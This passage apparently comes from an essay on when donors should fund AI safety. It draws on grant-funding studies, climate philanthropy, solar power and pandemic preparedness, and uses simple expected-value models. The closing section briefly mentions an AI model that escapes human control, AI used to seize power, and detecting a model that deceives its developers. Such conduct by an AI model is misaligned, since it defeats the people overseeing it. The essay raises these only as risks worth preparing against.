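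Part of the gap arose because fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40% compared with 59% of winners. If losers had applied as often as winners, and had succeeded at the same rate as the losers who did apply, about 15% of them would have won one, which would have closed a third of the gap. The rest came from winners succeeding more often when they applied, perhaps because the first award impressed reviewers or because the money gave winners time to write a stronger proposal.

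A much larger study, *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* (Traag, Brady and colleagues, 2025), found a much smaller effect in 109,624 applications to six funders in Europe and Canada. Across all applicants, 26% of early winners and 15% of early losers later received more funding. Among those near the funding line, the figures were 20% and 18%. Early success made people more likely to apply again but didn't improve their review scores.

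The true effect could be larger or smaller than that. Most of these funders had no strict cut-off, so Traag and colleagues had to estimate one. They could also follow people only within the same funder. A reviewer of *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding* pointed out that the study's statistical model leaves out new scientific fields and funders' decisions to move into them, the changes that matter most for AI safety.

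In British medical research, too, winners of early awards went on to raise more research income but didn't publish more or receive more citations overall. Stavropoulou and Viney (2026), in *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, compared 408 winners of Medical Research Council awards with 406 unsuccessful finalists, weighting the groups to match on age, earlier publications and other recorded traits. Women who won were cited more than women who didn't, and those interviewed valued the protected time and maternity policies that came with the awards. Weighting can't remove differences that nobody recorded, so this comparison is weaker than the Dutch one.

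### What carries over to AI safety

All three studies suggest that early money affects who gets later money, though the size of the effect varies a lot. AI safety may be closer to the Dutch case than to the larger study, because for years the field had one dominant funder and rejected applicants had few alternatives. But a typical early grant in AI safety is much smaller than €250,000.

However, a first grant can attract later money without doing much good. The later Dutch and European competitions would have given out their budgets regardless of who applied, so most of what the winners gained would otherwise have gone to other scientists. Likewise, when an AI safety grantee says a first grant helped it raise ten times as much later, much of that money might otherwise have gone to a similarly good group. The first donor adds value by picking a better group than later donors would have funded,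 or by keeping a good person in a field that is short of good people.

Scientists who are turned down for a Dutch grant usually remain scientists. Bol and colleagues checked that rejected applicants weren't applying less because they had left academia or the country. Someone who is turned down for an AI safety grant may leave the field for a job making AI more capable. Early grants could therefore do more to grow AI safety than to grow established sciences, but none of these studies measures that.

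AI safety funders could find out by following up applicants they narrowly rejected. About 90 people on each side of the cutoff would usually be enough to detect an effect as large as the Dutch one, and MATS could reach that number by pooling a few cohorts. Detecting a rise from 18% to 21% would take about 2,700 on each side, several times as many people as work in the whole field. Even without such a study, funders could tell strong rejected applicants how close they came, which Bol and colleagues suggest as a nearly free way to keep them applying.

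### How long an early direction lasts

Early donors can push a field the wrong way. The Singularity Institute began by trying to speed up the arrival of AGI, and turned to its dangers only in 2005. Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, the institute's main donor, who became DeepMind's first investor. A small network of people worried about AI helped launch the first company whose stated aim was to build AGI. People still disagree about whether that made the world safer, as they do about Open Philanthropy's later grant to OpenAI.

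A donor with more influence over a field's direction usually knows less about which direction is right. Suppose an early grant steers 100 future researchers towards an agenda that has a 60% chance of making each of them 50% more useful and a 40% chance of making them 50% less useful. The expected gain is 100 × (0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 10 researchers' worth of work. A few years later the donor is 70% sure, but can steer only 40 people because the rest have settled into other topics, so the expected gain is 40 × (0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5) = 8. The early grant has a slightly higher expected gain, but it also has a 40% chance of reducing the field's output by 50 researchers' worth of work, while the later one has a 30% chance of reducing it by 20.

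Larger sums can also override the direction set by early money. In 2015 Elon Musk and others pledged $1 billion to OpenAI, far more than donors had given to AI safety until then. Campos and Schiff describe how, over the next two years, influence moved from MIRI's circle to people who expected AI to improve more gradually and thought the safety problem was less difficult. They name Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Companies later attracted more of the researchers because they had the best models and paid the highest salaries.

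But some prominent members of MIRI's circle joined the new organisations, and the older vocabulary eventually reached governments, which opened AI safety institutes. Specific research plans didn't last as long. MIRI's approach lost its central place within about fifteen years, Open Philanthropy concentrated on benchmarks for about a year, and Google DeepMind was already pulling back from some of its interpretability research in late 2025. People and concepts seem to outlast research agendas, so a donor shouldn't value a grant as if its topic will still guide the field in ten years.

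### Influence in 2026

A gift of the same size is now a much smaller share of the field's funding. In 2017, $1 million was 11% of what the field spent, but it is less than 0.1% of what Coefficient alone expects to commit this year. A donor would now need to give more than $110 million to have the same share. Very few donors can give that much, though Coefficient did so with Resolution.

Even a donor that large can probably expect less growth in the field's funding than donors could in 2017. Coefficient's commitments this year are over 110 times what the field spent in 2017. In Chuzeville's scenario, which includes a very large influx of new money, funding in 2028 is only about seven times Coefficient's current commitments. Each dollar given today can therefore influence far fewer later dollars than one given in 2017.

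The new money does make it more valuable, for a short time, to help good groups become established. Wealthy people who start giving in 2027 will probably look first at organisations that already have staff, results and respected backers. A donor who helps a group reach that point this winter may help it attract later funding, as the first grant did for the Dutch winners. This does good overall only if the group is better than those it displaces or can use money that would otherwise go unspent.

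Small donors can still provide a large share of the funding for subjects that large funders have barely supported. The welfare of AI systems was one such subject in 2023, when $7,200 paid for the work that led to Eleos AI. But a new agenda may not have long to spread. The Singularity Institute worked for about fifteen years before large donors arrived, while an agenda that starts in 2026 has four years if very capable AI comes in 2030.

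## Comparison with climate and pandemic-preparedness philanthropy

Donors to climate and pandemic-preparedness work also had to choose between giving early and giving late, and enough time has passed to see how some of their decisions turned out. Governments spend far more than philanthropists in both fields, so a donor's best chance of making a difference was usually to change what governments did or to have something ready when governments needed it.

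### A billion dollars for climate in 2008

Six American foundations paid for *Design to Win* (California Environmental Associates, 2007), a plan for climate philanthropy. It estimated from interviews with 28 mostly American foundations that existing giving was about $210 million a year, and it called for roughly $600 million a year more.

The plan's reason for hurrying was lock-in. China was building the equivalent of two 500-megawatt coal plants every week, and each would run for more than 50 years. Preventing a plant is much cheaper than closing or refitting it later, and the same is true of wasteful buildings and cities designed around cars. Each year of delay therefore turned some cheap emissions reductions into expensive ones, so V was falling. California Environmental Associates warned that the world could lose the fight against climate change within a decade.

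The following year the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created ClimateWorks to carry out the plan. They pledged more than $1 billion over five years, about as much per year as all the surveyed foundations had been giving. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* describes its $500 million share as the largest grant in the foundation's history.

Four years later, ClimateWorks had to start again under a new chief executive. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) recounts that ClimateWorks paid the consultancy McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to work out where money would cut emissions most by 2030. Gayle Peterson, who wrote a case study of ClimateWorks commissioned by Hewlett and Packard, called it "a billion-dollar bet that went bust." The case study found that ClimateWorks had expected new donors to follow the resulting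 strategy but couldn't attract any. ClimateWorks had also invested heavily in efforts to secure an international agreement at Copenhagen in 2009 and a US climate law, and both failed.

*The failure of climate philanthropy* (Gunther, 2018) extended that verdict to the whole field because yearly greenhouse gas emissions had grown from 35 billion to nearly 50 billion tonnes in two decades. A reply in The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Defeatism About Philanthropy's Role in Curbing Climate Change Unwarranted* (2018), objected that "defeatism masquerades as accountability." Rising emissions show that donors missed their goal, but they are little evidence of how much difference the money made, since emissions might have risen more without it. Gunther himself credits ClimateWorks with coordinating work to replace polluting refrigerants in developing countries.

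His complaint about secrecy is harder to answer. He found only two assessments of this giving, and one of them, an independent report on ClimateWorks, became public only because WikiLeaks published a board member's emails. A donor who had waited to learn from the billion-dollar experiment would have learned much less than the people who ran it.

### Cap-and-trade and health reform

Climate donors wanted the US to pass a cap-and-trade law, which would limit total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. An alliance of large companies and environmental groups published a detailed proposal in January 2009, and the House of Representatives passed a version 219 to 212 that June. In July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader gave up on passing a bill because no version had any chance of getting 60 votes.

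In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) compares this campaign with the successful one for health reform. The foundation Atlantic Philanthropies began funding a network called Health Care for America Now early in 2008, before anyone knew who would be president. Atlantic eventually gave $27 million of the network's $47 million. The network linked unions and community groups in dozens of states, so that people could press their own members of Congress. Health reform nearly died in January 2010, when Democrats lost a Senate seat in Massachusetts. The network was ready to push wavering Democrats to support a compromise, which Congress passed in March.

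Climate campaigners had more money but nothing comparable. A group founded by Al Gore had $80–100 million a year from 2006 and spent much of it on advertising. Another campaign started only after the House vote in 2009 and spent about $50 million on advertising. In a national poll in May 2009, 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Timing therefore explains only part of the difference. The second advertising campaign probably started too late to build local support, but Gore's group had a three-year head start. The health money was different because it paid for organisations that could keep working when the plan changed. The network dropped its preferred proposal, a public insurance option, and kept campaigning for the rest of the bill.

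But two campaigns are weak evidence for this. Health reform had been a Democratic priority for decades, while Democrats from coal and oil states had strong reasons to oppose a carbon cap. Senate insiders whom Skocpol interviewed also dismissed the health network's contribution. She thinks they were wrong, because they didn't see the pressure on House members at home, but she can't show that the bill would have failed without that pressure.

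Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight* agrees with Skocpol that the Republican Party's move to the right was the root cause of cap-and-trade's failure, but adds that lots of people failed to see it coming. The warning signs were public. On an environmental group's own 100-point scale of environmental votes, the gap between the parties in Congress grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000.

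Climate donors' best-documented mistake was funding too narrow a range of groups and policies. Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, reports that the main foundations gave more than $368 million for climate work between 2008 and 2011, and that 25 groups received over half of it. The figure comes from his earlier report, which Skocpol thinks overstated the campaigners' resources, but she agrees that donors concentrated on one policy. When the cap-and-trade bill stalled, senators proposed alternatives, including a carbon tax with the revenue returned to households, but nobody had built a coalition to support them.

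The failed campaign may also have set back later efforts. Skocpol argues that it mobilized opponents who then kept Republicans from compromising on climate at all. If she is right, a failed push can lower V for everyone who gives afterwards, and donors should consider that risk before backing a bill that is likely to fail.

In Nisbet's sample of 2,502 grants made between 2011 and 2015, foundations did change course, moving money towards state and city policies, low-income communities and campaigns against fossil fuel companies. Bloomberg Philanthropies financed one of the better-known efforts, the Sierra Club's campaign to close coal plants. Many plants closed, but cheap shale gas was making old coal plants unprofitable at the same time, so the campaign can't be credited with every closure.

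### Early support for solar power

In 1991 three foundations created the Energy Foundation, which promoted renewable power long before it could compete on price. Gunther credits it with laying the groundwork for renewable energy policies in 29 states. The Energy Foundation itself claims to have also started a solar industry on the West Coast.

Early buyers of solar panels helped later ones because the price falls as the industry gains experience. Historically, each doubling of the total ever produced has cut the price by about a fifth. At that rate, adding one gigawatt lowers the price of the next panel by 3% when the world has 10, as it did around 2007, but by only 0.03% when it has 1,000, as it did in 2022. The early gigawatt costs more than four times as much, but the percentage price cut per dollar is still about 23 times as large.

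This is a strong reason to support such a technology early. But governments and electricity customers paid for nearly all the solar panels, and German subsidies and Chinese factories did much more to lower prices than any foundation. Inside Philanthropy's *A Bigger Tent* says that prices fell "thanks in part to" policies that American donors had long supported. That is plausible, but nobody has measured how much those policies contributed. Donors paid for advocacy, and their impact depends on how many of the policies governments would have adopted anyway.

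Solar also shows that early assessments can mislead. After 2010, critics faulted foundations for favouring renewables over nuclear power and carbon capture, and many experts doubted that renewables could replace fossil fuels on a large scale. Renewables are now generally the cheapest source of energy (Menon and Dooley, 2026, *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020*). A donor reviewing the field in 2010 might have stopped funding renewables, which went on to do best.

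### The law of 2022 and its partial repeal

Twelve years after cap-and-trade failed, Congress passed the Inflation Reduction Act, which put about $369 billion towards energy and climate over a decade. It got through the Senate by one vote, and the deciding senator was Joe Manchin, a Democrat from West Virginia.

Donors had prepared in several ways. *What Was Philanthropy's Role in Passing the Biggest Climate Bill* describes how the Sloan Foundation supported research at Tufts University on a national green bank and better loan guarantees, both of which ended up in the bill. Foundations also gave millions to the charitable arm of the Sunrise Movement, a youth group that protested against Manchin. Bill Gates had spent at least three years getting to know Manchin.

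None of this shows that any particular grant was necessary. The article warns against crediting a single grant or strategy, and the head of the Tufts project said she had "no idea" whether its policy briefs were influential. It is clearer that researchers and advocacy groups carried over from 2010, because they could adapt to the new politics. A donor who had kept the old bill ready for the next opportunity would have had the wrong bill, because the new law subsidised clean energy instead of capping emissions and needed no Republican votes.

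A dollar can also do a lot in a crowded field when the sums at stake are this large. If a $50 million campaign raised the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, it would add an expected $3.7 billion in public spending, or $74 for each dollar donated.

But Congress cut the law back within three years. On 4 July 2025 President Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which had also passed the Senate by one vote. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Budget Bill Upends Critical Federal Energy Policies* reports that the tax credit effectively closed for many wind and solar projects that hadn't started construction by July 2026. The other clean electricity credits, including those for batteries, start to phase out in 2034. Nuclear and geothermal power keep many of their incentives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable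 Energy Investments* (2025).

A year later, the Roosevelt Institute's *Where America's Clean Energy, Manufacturing, and Emissions Trajectories Stand* (2026) found that the repeal alone had done less damage than it could have, but that the repeal and the administration's support for fossil fuels had together put earlier emissions goals further out of reach. If half of the $369 billion is never spent, the campaign in the example moved $37 per dollar instead of $74. Some of what companies built in the meantime will last, but nobody is left to defend a law if donors stop giving once it passes.

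### What happened to V as climate giving grew

Climate philanthropy has grown a lot since 2007. The table combines the 2007 survey with estimates that ClimateWorks has published since, including those in *New report highlights five years of climate philanthropy trends* (2024) and *Funding trends 2026* (2026). The 2019 figures appear in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations and Big Donors Gave at Least $5 Billion Worldwide* (2020). The 2023 foundation figure is calculated from the 2024 figure, which was 30% higher. The last column shows what V would be under logarithmic returns if the number of good openings had stayed the same.

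| Year | Foundations | Foundations and individuals | V compared with 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | $0.21 billion | No estimate | 1 |
| 2019 | $1.68 billion | $5–9 billion | 0.13 |
| 2023 | About $4.6 billion | $9.3–15.8 billion | 0.05 |
| 2024 | $6 billion | $11.7–18.4 billion | 0.04 |

The true fall is certainly smaller. The 2007 survey missed many funders outside the United States, so some of the growth comes from better counting. Good giving opportunities have also multiplied. Companies and governments invested $2.2 trillion in clean energy in 2025, and a grant that influences where a little of that money goes can achieve things that were impossible when hardly anyone was investing.

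A donor who saved from 2008 to 2019 at 8% a year would have turned each dollar into $2.33, while foundation giving rose about eightfold. Under logarithmic returns, the donor would have done more good by waiting only if good openings had become at least 3.4 times as numerous. That may well have happened, since solar power was cheap by 2019 and a protest movement had formed. But early donors helped bring about some of those changes, and they wouldn't have if everyone had waited.

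V also varies widely within the field. The United States and Europe receive more than 70% of the foundation money directed to a single country or region. Menon and Dooley report that funders find few established grantees in Africa, Asia and Latin America and worry about absorptive capacity there. Climate donors have known about this gap for years, yet it grew in 2024. Large sums of new money seem to go to places that already have organisations, so the best giving opportunities may be in places where someone must first create one.

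Coefficient Giving estimated that climate giving in 2023 was 20 times AI safety giving in 2024. That gap has since narrowed, as Coefficient's own AI commitments have risen by more than $800 million a year. If other AI donors and climate donors have given the same as in 2024, the ratio is now between 7 and 14.

Even a ratio of 20 wouldn't mean that a dollar does more good in AI safety. If climate has 20 times as many funding opportunities of the same quality, V is equal in the two fields. Climate donors can try to change power stations, farms and buildings in every country, while much of AI safety concerns a few companies and a few thousand specialists. The comparison strongly suggests that society could afford to spend far more on AI safety, but it is a poor guide to what the next dollar would do.

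The speed of growth is a more useful comparison. Foundation giving for climate took eleven years to grow eightfold, about 21% a year, while Coefficient's AI commitments have grown sixfold in two years. Climate groups had much longer to hire and train people, and their funders' one attempt to double the field at once, through ClimateWorks, went badly. ClimateWorks failed partly because of its own problems, such as rigid planning, so AI safety donors needn't expect the same result. But they have less time to notice if a large grant is going wrong.

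### What donors had ready for COVID-19

Philanthropic funding for biosecurity was unsteady even before COVID-19. The Alfred P. Sloan Foundation spent about $44 million on it in the decade after 2000 and then ended the programme. Open Philanthropy entered later, and in 2017 it gave $16 million to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In October 2019 the centre ran an exercise in which officials and executives responded to a fictional coronavirus pandemic. An index it helped produce that month ranked the United States the best-prepared country in the world. The centre foresaw the danger, but there is little evidence that any government responded better because of the exercise.

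Vaccine development is a better test of the value of early funding. Canadian government scientists had a promising Ebola vaccine about a decade before the 2014–2016 epidemic, but companies had little commercial reason to put it through large trials. By the time a trial in Guinea showed in 2015 that it worked very well, most of the epidemic's more than 11,000 victims had died.

In January 2017, governments and foundations launched the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) with $460 million. The Gates Foundation and the Wellcome Trust each gave $100 million, and Germany, Japan and Norway supplied the rest. CEPI funded vaccines against a few known threats, including MERS, which is caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus. It also funded methods for quickly making vaccines against previously unknown viruses.

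On 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the new virus's genome, CEPI announced funding for three vaccine projects. One was Moderna's, and CEPI paid for the doses in its first trial, which began in March. CEPI had also supported a MERS vaccine at Oxford University, whose researchers used the same method for the COVID-19 vaccine they developed with AstraZeneca.

CEPI was clearly prepared, but its counterfactual impact is uncertain. Moderna had been working with US government scientists, who had already learned from MERS how to design the key protein. It could probably have raised the modest sum needed for the first doses elsewhere. The other two projects in the January announcement never produced an approved vaccine. Pfizer and BioNTech, whose vaccine was the first authorised in Britain and the United States, took no money from CEPI.

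CEPI's value as an investment depends on how much sooner it made vaccination happen. Countries were reporting more than 10,000 COVID-19 deaths a day in January 2021. Assuming that each day CEPI saved prevented 5,000 deaths, its first $460 million cost $92,000 per life saved if it brought vaccination forward by one day, and about $3,000 if it brought it forward by thirty. The lower figure compares well with the best global health charities. The calculation ignores CEPI's later spending and its work on other diseases.

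Late money also did a great deal of good. The US government put more than $10 billion into vaccines in 2020, and this effort worked so well partly because the underlying research already existed. Few philanthropists could add much at that scale, but some helped by acting quickly. Fast Grants, a fund that the economist Tyler Cowen and the businessman Patrick Collison started in April 2020, gave scientists over $50 million and usually decided within 48 hours. In the organisers' own survey, 64% of respondents said the work wouldn't have happened without the grant. Even allowing for some flattery, a donor who had saved money for the emergency could evidently still use it well if they could decide within days.

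### When attention faded

Congress mostly didn't fund the Biden administration's proposals to prepare for the next pandemic, though one might expect V for preparedness to be highest just after a pandemic, when everyone can see the need. President Biden proposed $30 billion in March 2021. That September his administration published a plan costing $65.3 billion over seven to ten years, and in 2022 it asked Congress for $81.7 billion over five. Congress did create a White House office for preparedness.

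Climate funding did much better in the same negotiations. In November 2021 the House passed a large spending bill with about $555 billion for climate and a much smaller amount for public health and preparedness. Manchin blocked it, and a smaller version passed as the Inflation Reduction Act. That act included about two-thirds of the original climate money but nothing for pandemic preparedness, even though COVID-19 had just killed about a million Americans.

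The difference is probably partly due to what donors had built. By 2022, climate advocates had decades of policy research, allies in trade unions and an industry that stood to gain from subsidies. Preparedness advocates had some respected research centres and a new lobbying group, Guarding Against Pandemics, that depended heavily on Sam Bankman-Fried. A political committee he financed also spent more than $10 million on one congressional candidate who campaigned on pandemic preparedness but lost his primary in May 2022. Bankman-Fried's fortune was gone by November. But climate was also a higher priority for Democratic voters, so even better-organised pandemic donors might have lost.

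International donors were losing interest too. CEPI asked for $3.5 billion for its next five years, but a summit in March 2022 raised a little over $1.5 billion. Later that year the World Bank opened a preparedness fund with about $1.4 billion, although it and the World Health Organization had estimated that preparedness needed an extra $10.5 billion a year in international funding. Even Coefficient made only $30 million in biosecurity grants in 2024, though it has made more than $150 million so far this year.

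This pattern gives patient donors an opportunity. Suppose a group raises $8 million in the year after a disaster, and its funding then halves each year, reaching $1 million in the fourth. Under logarithmic returns, V is then eight times as high as in the first year, so a donation made after others have left does far more good than one made during the rush. A donor can do even better by promising the later years' money at the start, so that the group doesn't have to lay off staff and rehire them before the next emergency.

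### One bill or many chances

These lessons are useful only if there is a later opportunity to apply them. Climate campaigners lost in 2010 and got another chance in 2022. Pandemics and major outbreaks also recur, as with SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. Most are small enough that the world can learn from them. If very capable AI arrives in 2030, AI safety may have only about four years.

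A simple model shows how much this matters. Suppose donors can put everything into one bill, which then has a 40% chance of passing, with nothing left if it fails. Or they can put part of the money into lasting organisations, which lowers the bill's chance to 30% but gives them another 30% chance if a second window opens in time. If the probability of a second window is w, the more patient plan succeeds with probability

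0.30 + 0.70 × w × 0.30

This is better than 40% only if w is above 48%. If windows open at random, w depends on the average gap between them and on how long donors have.

| Average gap between windows | w with 4 years left | Patient plan succeeds | w with 10 years left | Patient plan succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 years, as for US climate law | 28% | 36% | 57% | 42% |
| 6 years, roughly as for major outbreaks | 49% | 40% | 81% | 47% |
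| 2 years | 86% | 48% | 99% | 51% |

Since ChatGPT appeared, chances to pass AI laws have come more often than chances to pass climate laws did, perhaps every two years if state laws count. At that pace, the patient plan is better even with a 2030 deadline. If chances were as rare as they were for climate, staking everything on one bill would be better with four years left, and the usual lesson of 2010 would be wrong for AI. But the model leaves out Skocpol's point that a failed campaign can strengthen opponents, which would make the all-or-nothing plan look worse.

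Short deadlines make weak laws less valuable too. In health care, a compromise helped people at once, and supporters could build on it later. Grist's *Beyond baby steps* replied to Skocpol that climate change, unlike health care, is a "time-limited" problem, and that after so much delay the easy first steps no longer help much. AI may be a more extreme case. A law that only requires companies to publish safety plans could be amended over ten years to require testing, but there may not be time for that.

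Laws on AI safety may also be easy to undo. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 survived a repeal attempt in 2017 by a single vote, after it had given millions of people insurance they didn't want to lose. Fewer people had benefits to defend in the clean energy credits, and voters would notice even less if they lost a law requiring companies to test their models. Donors who help pass such a law will probably need to fund its defence too.

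### Lock-in and learning in AI

Early climate money could prevent lock-in, an advantage that AI safety money mostly lacks. Stopping a coal plant from being built prevents 50 years of emissions. AI models go out of date within months, so a donor who misses the chance to make one model safer soon gets another with its successor. There are exceptions, such as a model that escapes human control or a small group that uses AI to seize power, and those could be even harder to reverse than the construction of a coal plant.

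Solar power's other advantage was that it eventually paid for itself. Once panels were cheap enough, people bought them even if they didn't care about the climate, and the growing market cut the price further. Most AI safety research, such as work to prove that a hypothetical future system would behave well, has no such customers, so it stops when donors or AI companies stop paying for it. Security tools and software checking are more like solar. Theorem, which develops ways to verify that AI-written code is correct, was a research nonprofit when Coefficient supported it and is now a startup with commercial backing. If such a company finds enough customers, work started with an early grant can continue without further donations.

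CEPI is the closer model for most other AI safety work, since it funded preparations for an emergency whose date and details nobody knew. An AI safety donor can likewise fund tested ways to detect a model that is deceiving its developers, or a team that can investigate an accident within days, before either is needed. But CEPI knew roughly what a vaccine against the next virus would have to do. Researchers are less sure what a dangerous AI system will look like, so more of what they prepare will prove useless. Small warnings would help them choose what to prepare, as MERS helped vaccine scientists, so donors have reason to keep some money available for work that those warnings show is needed.
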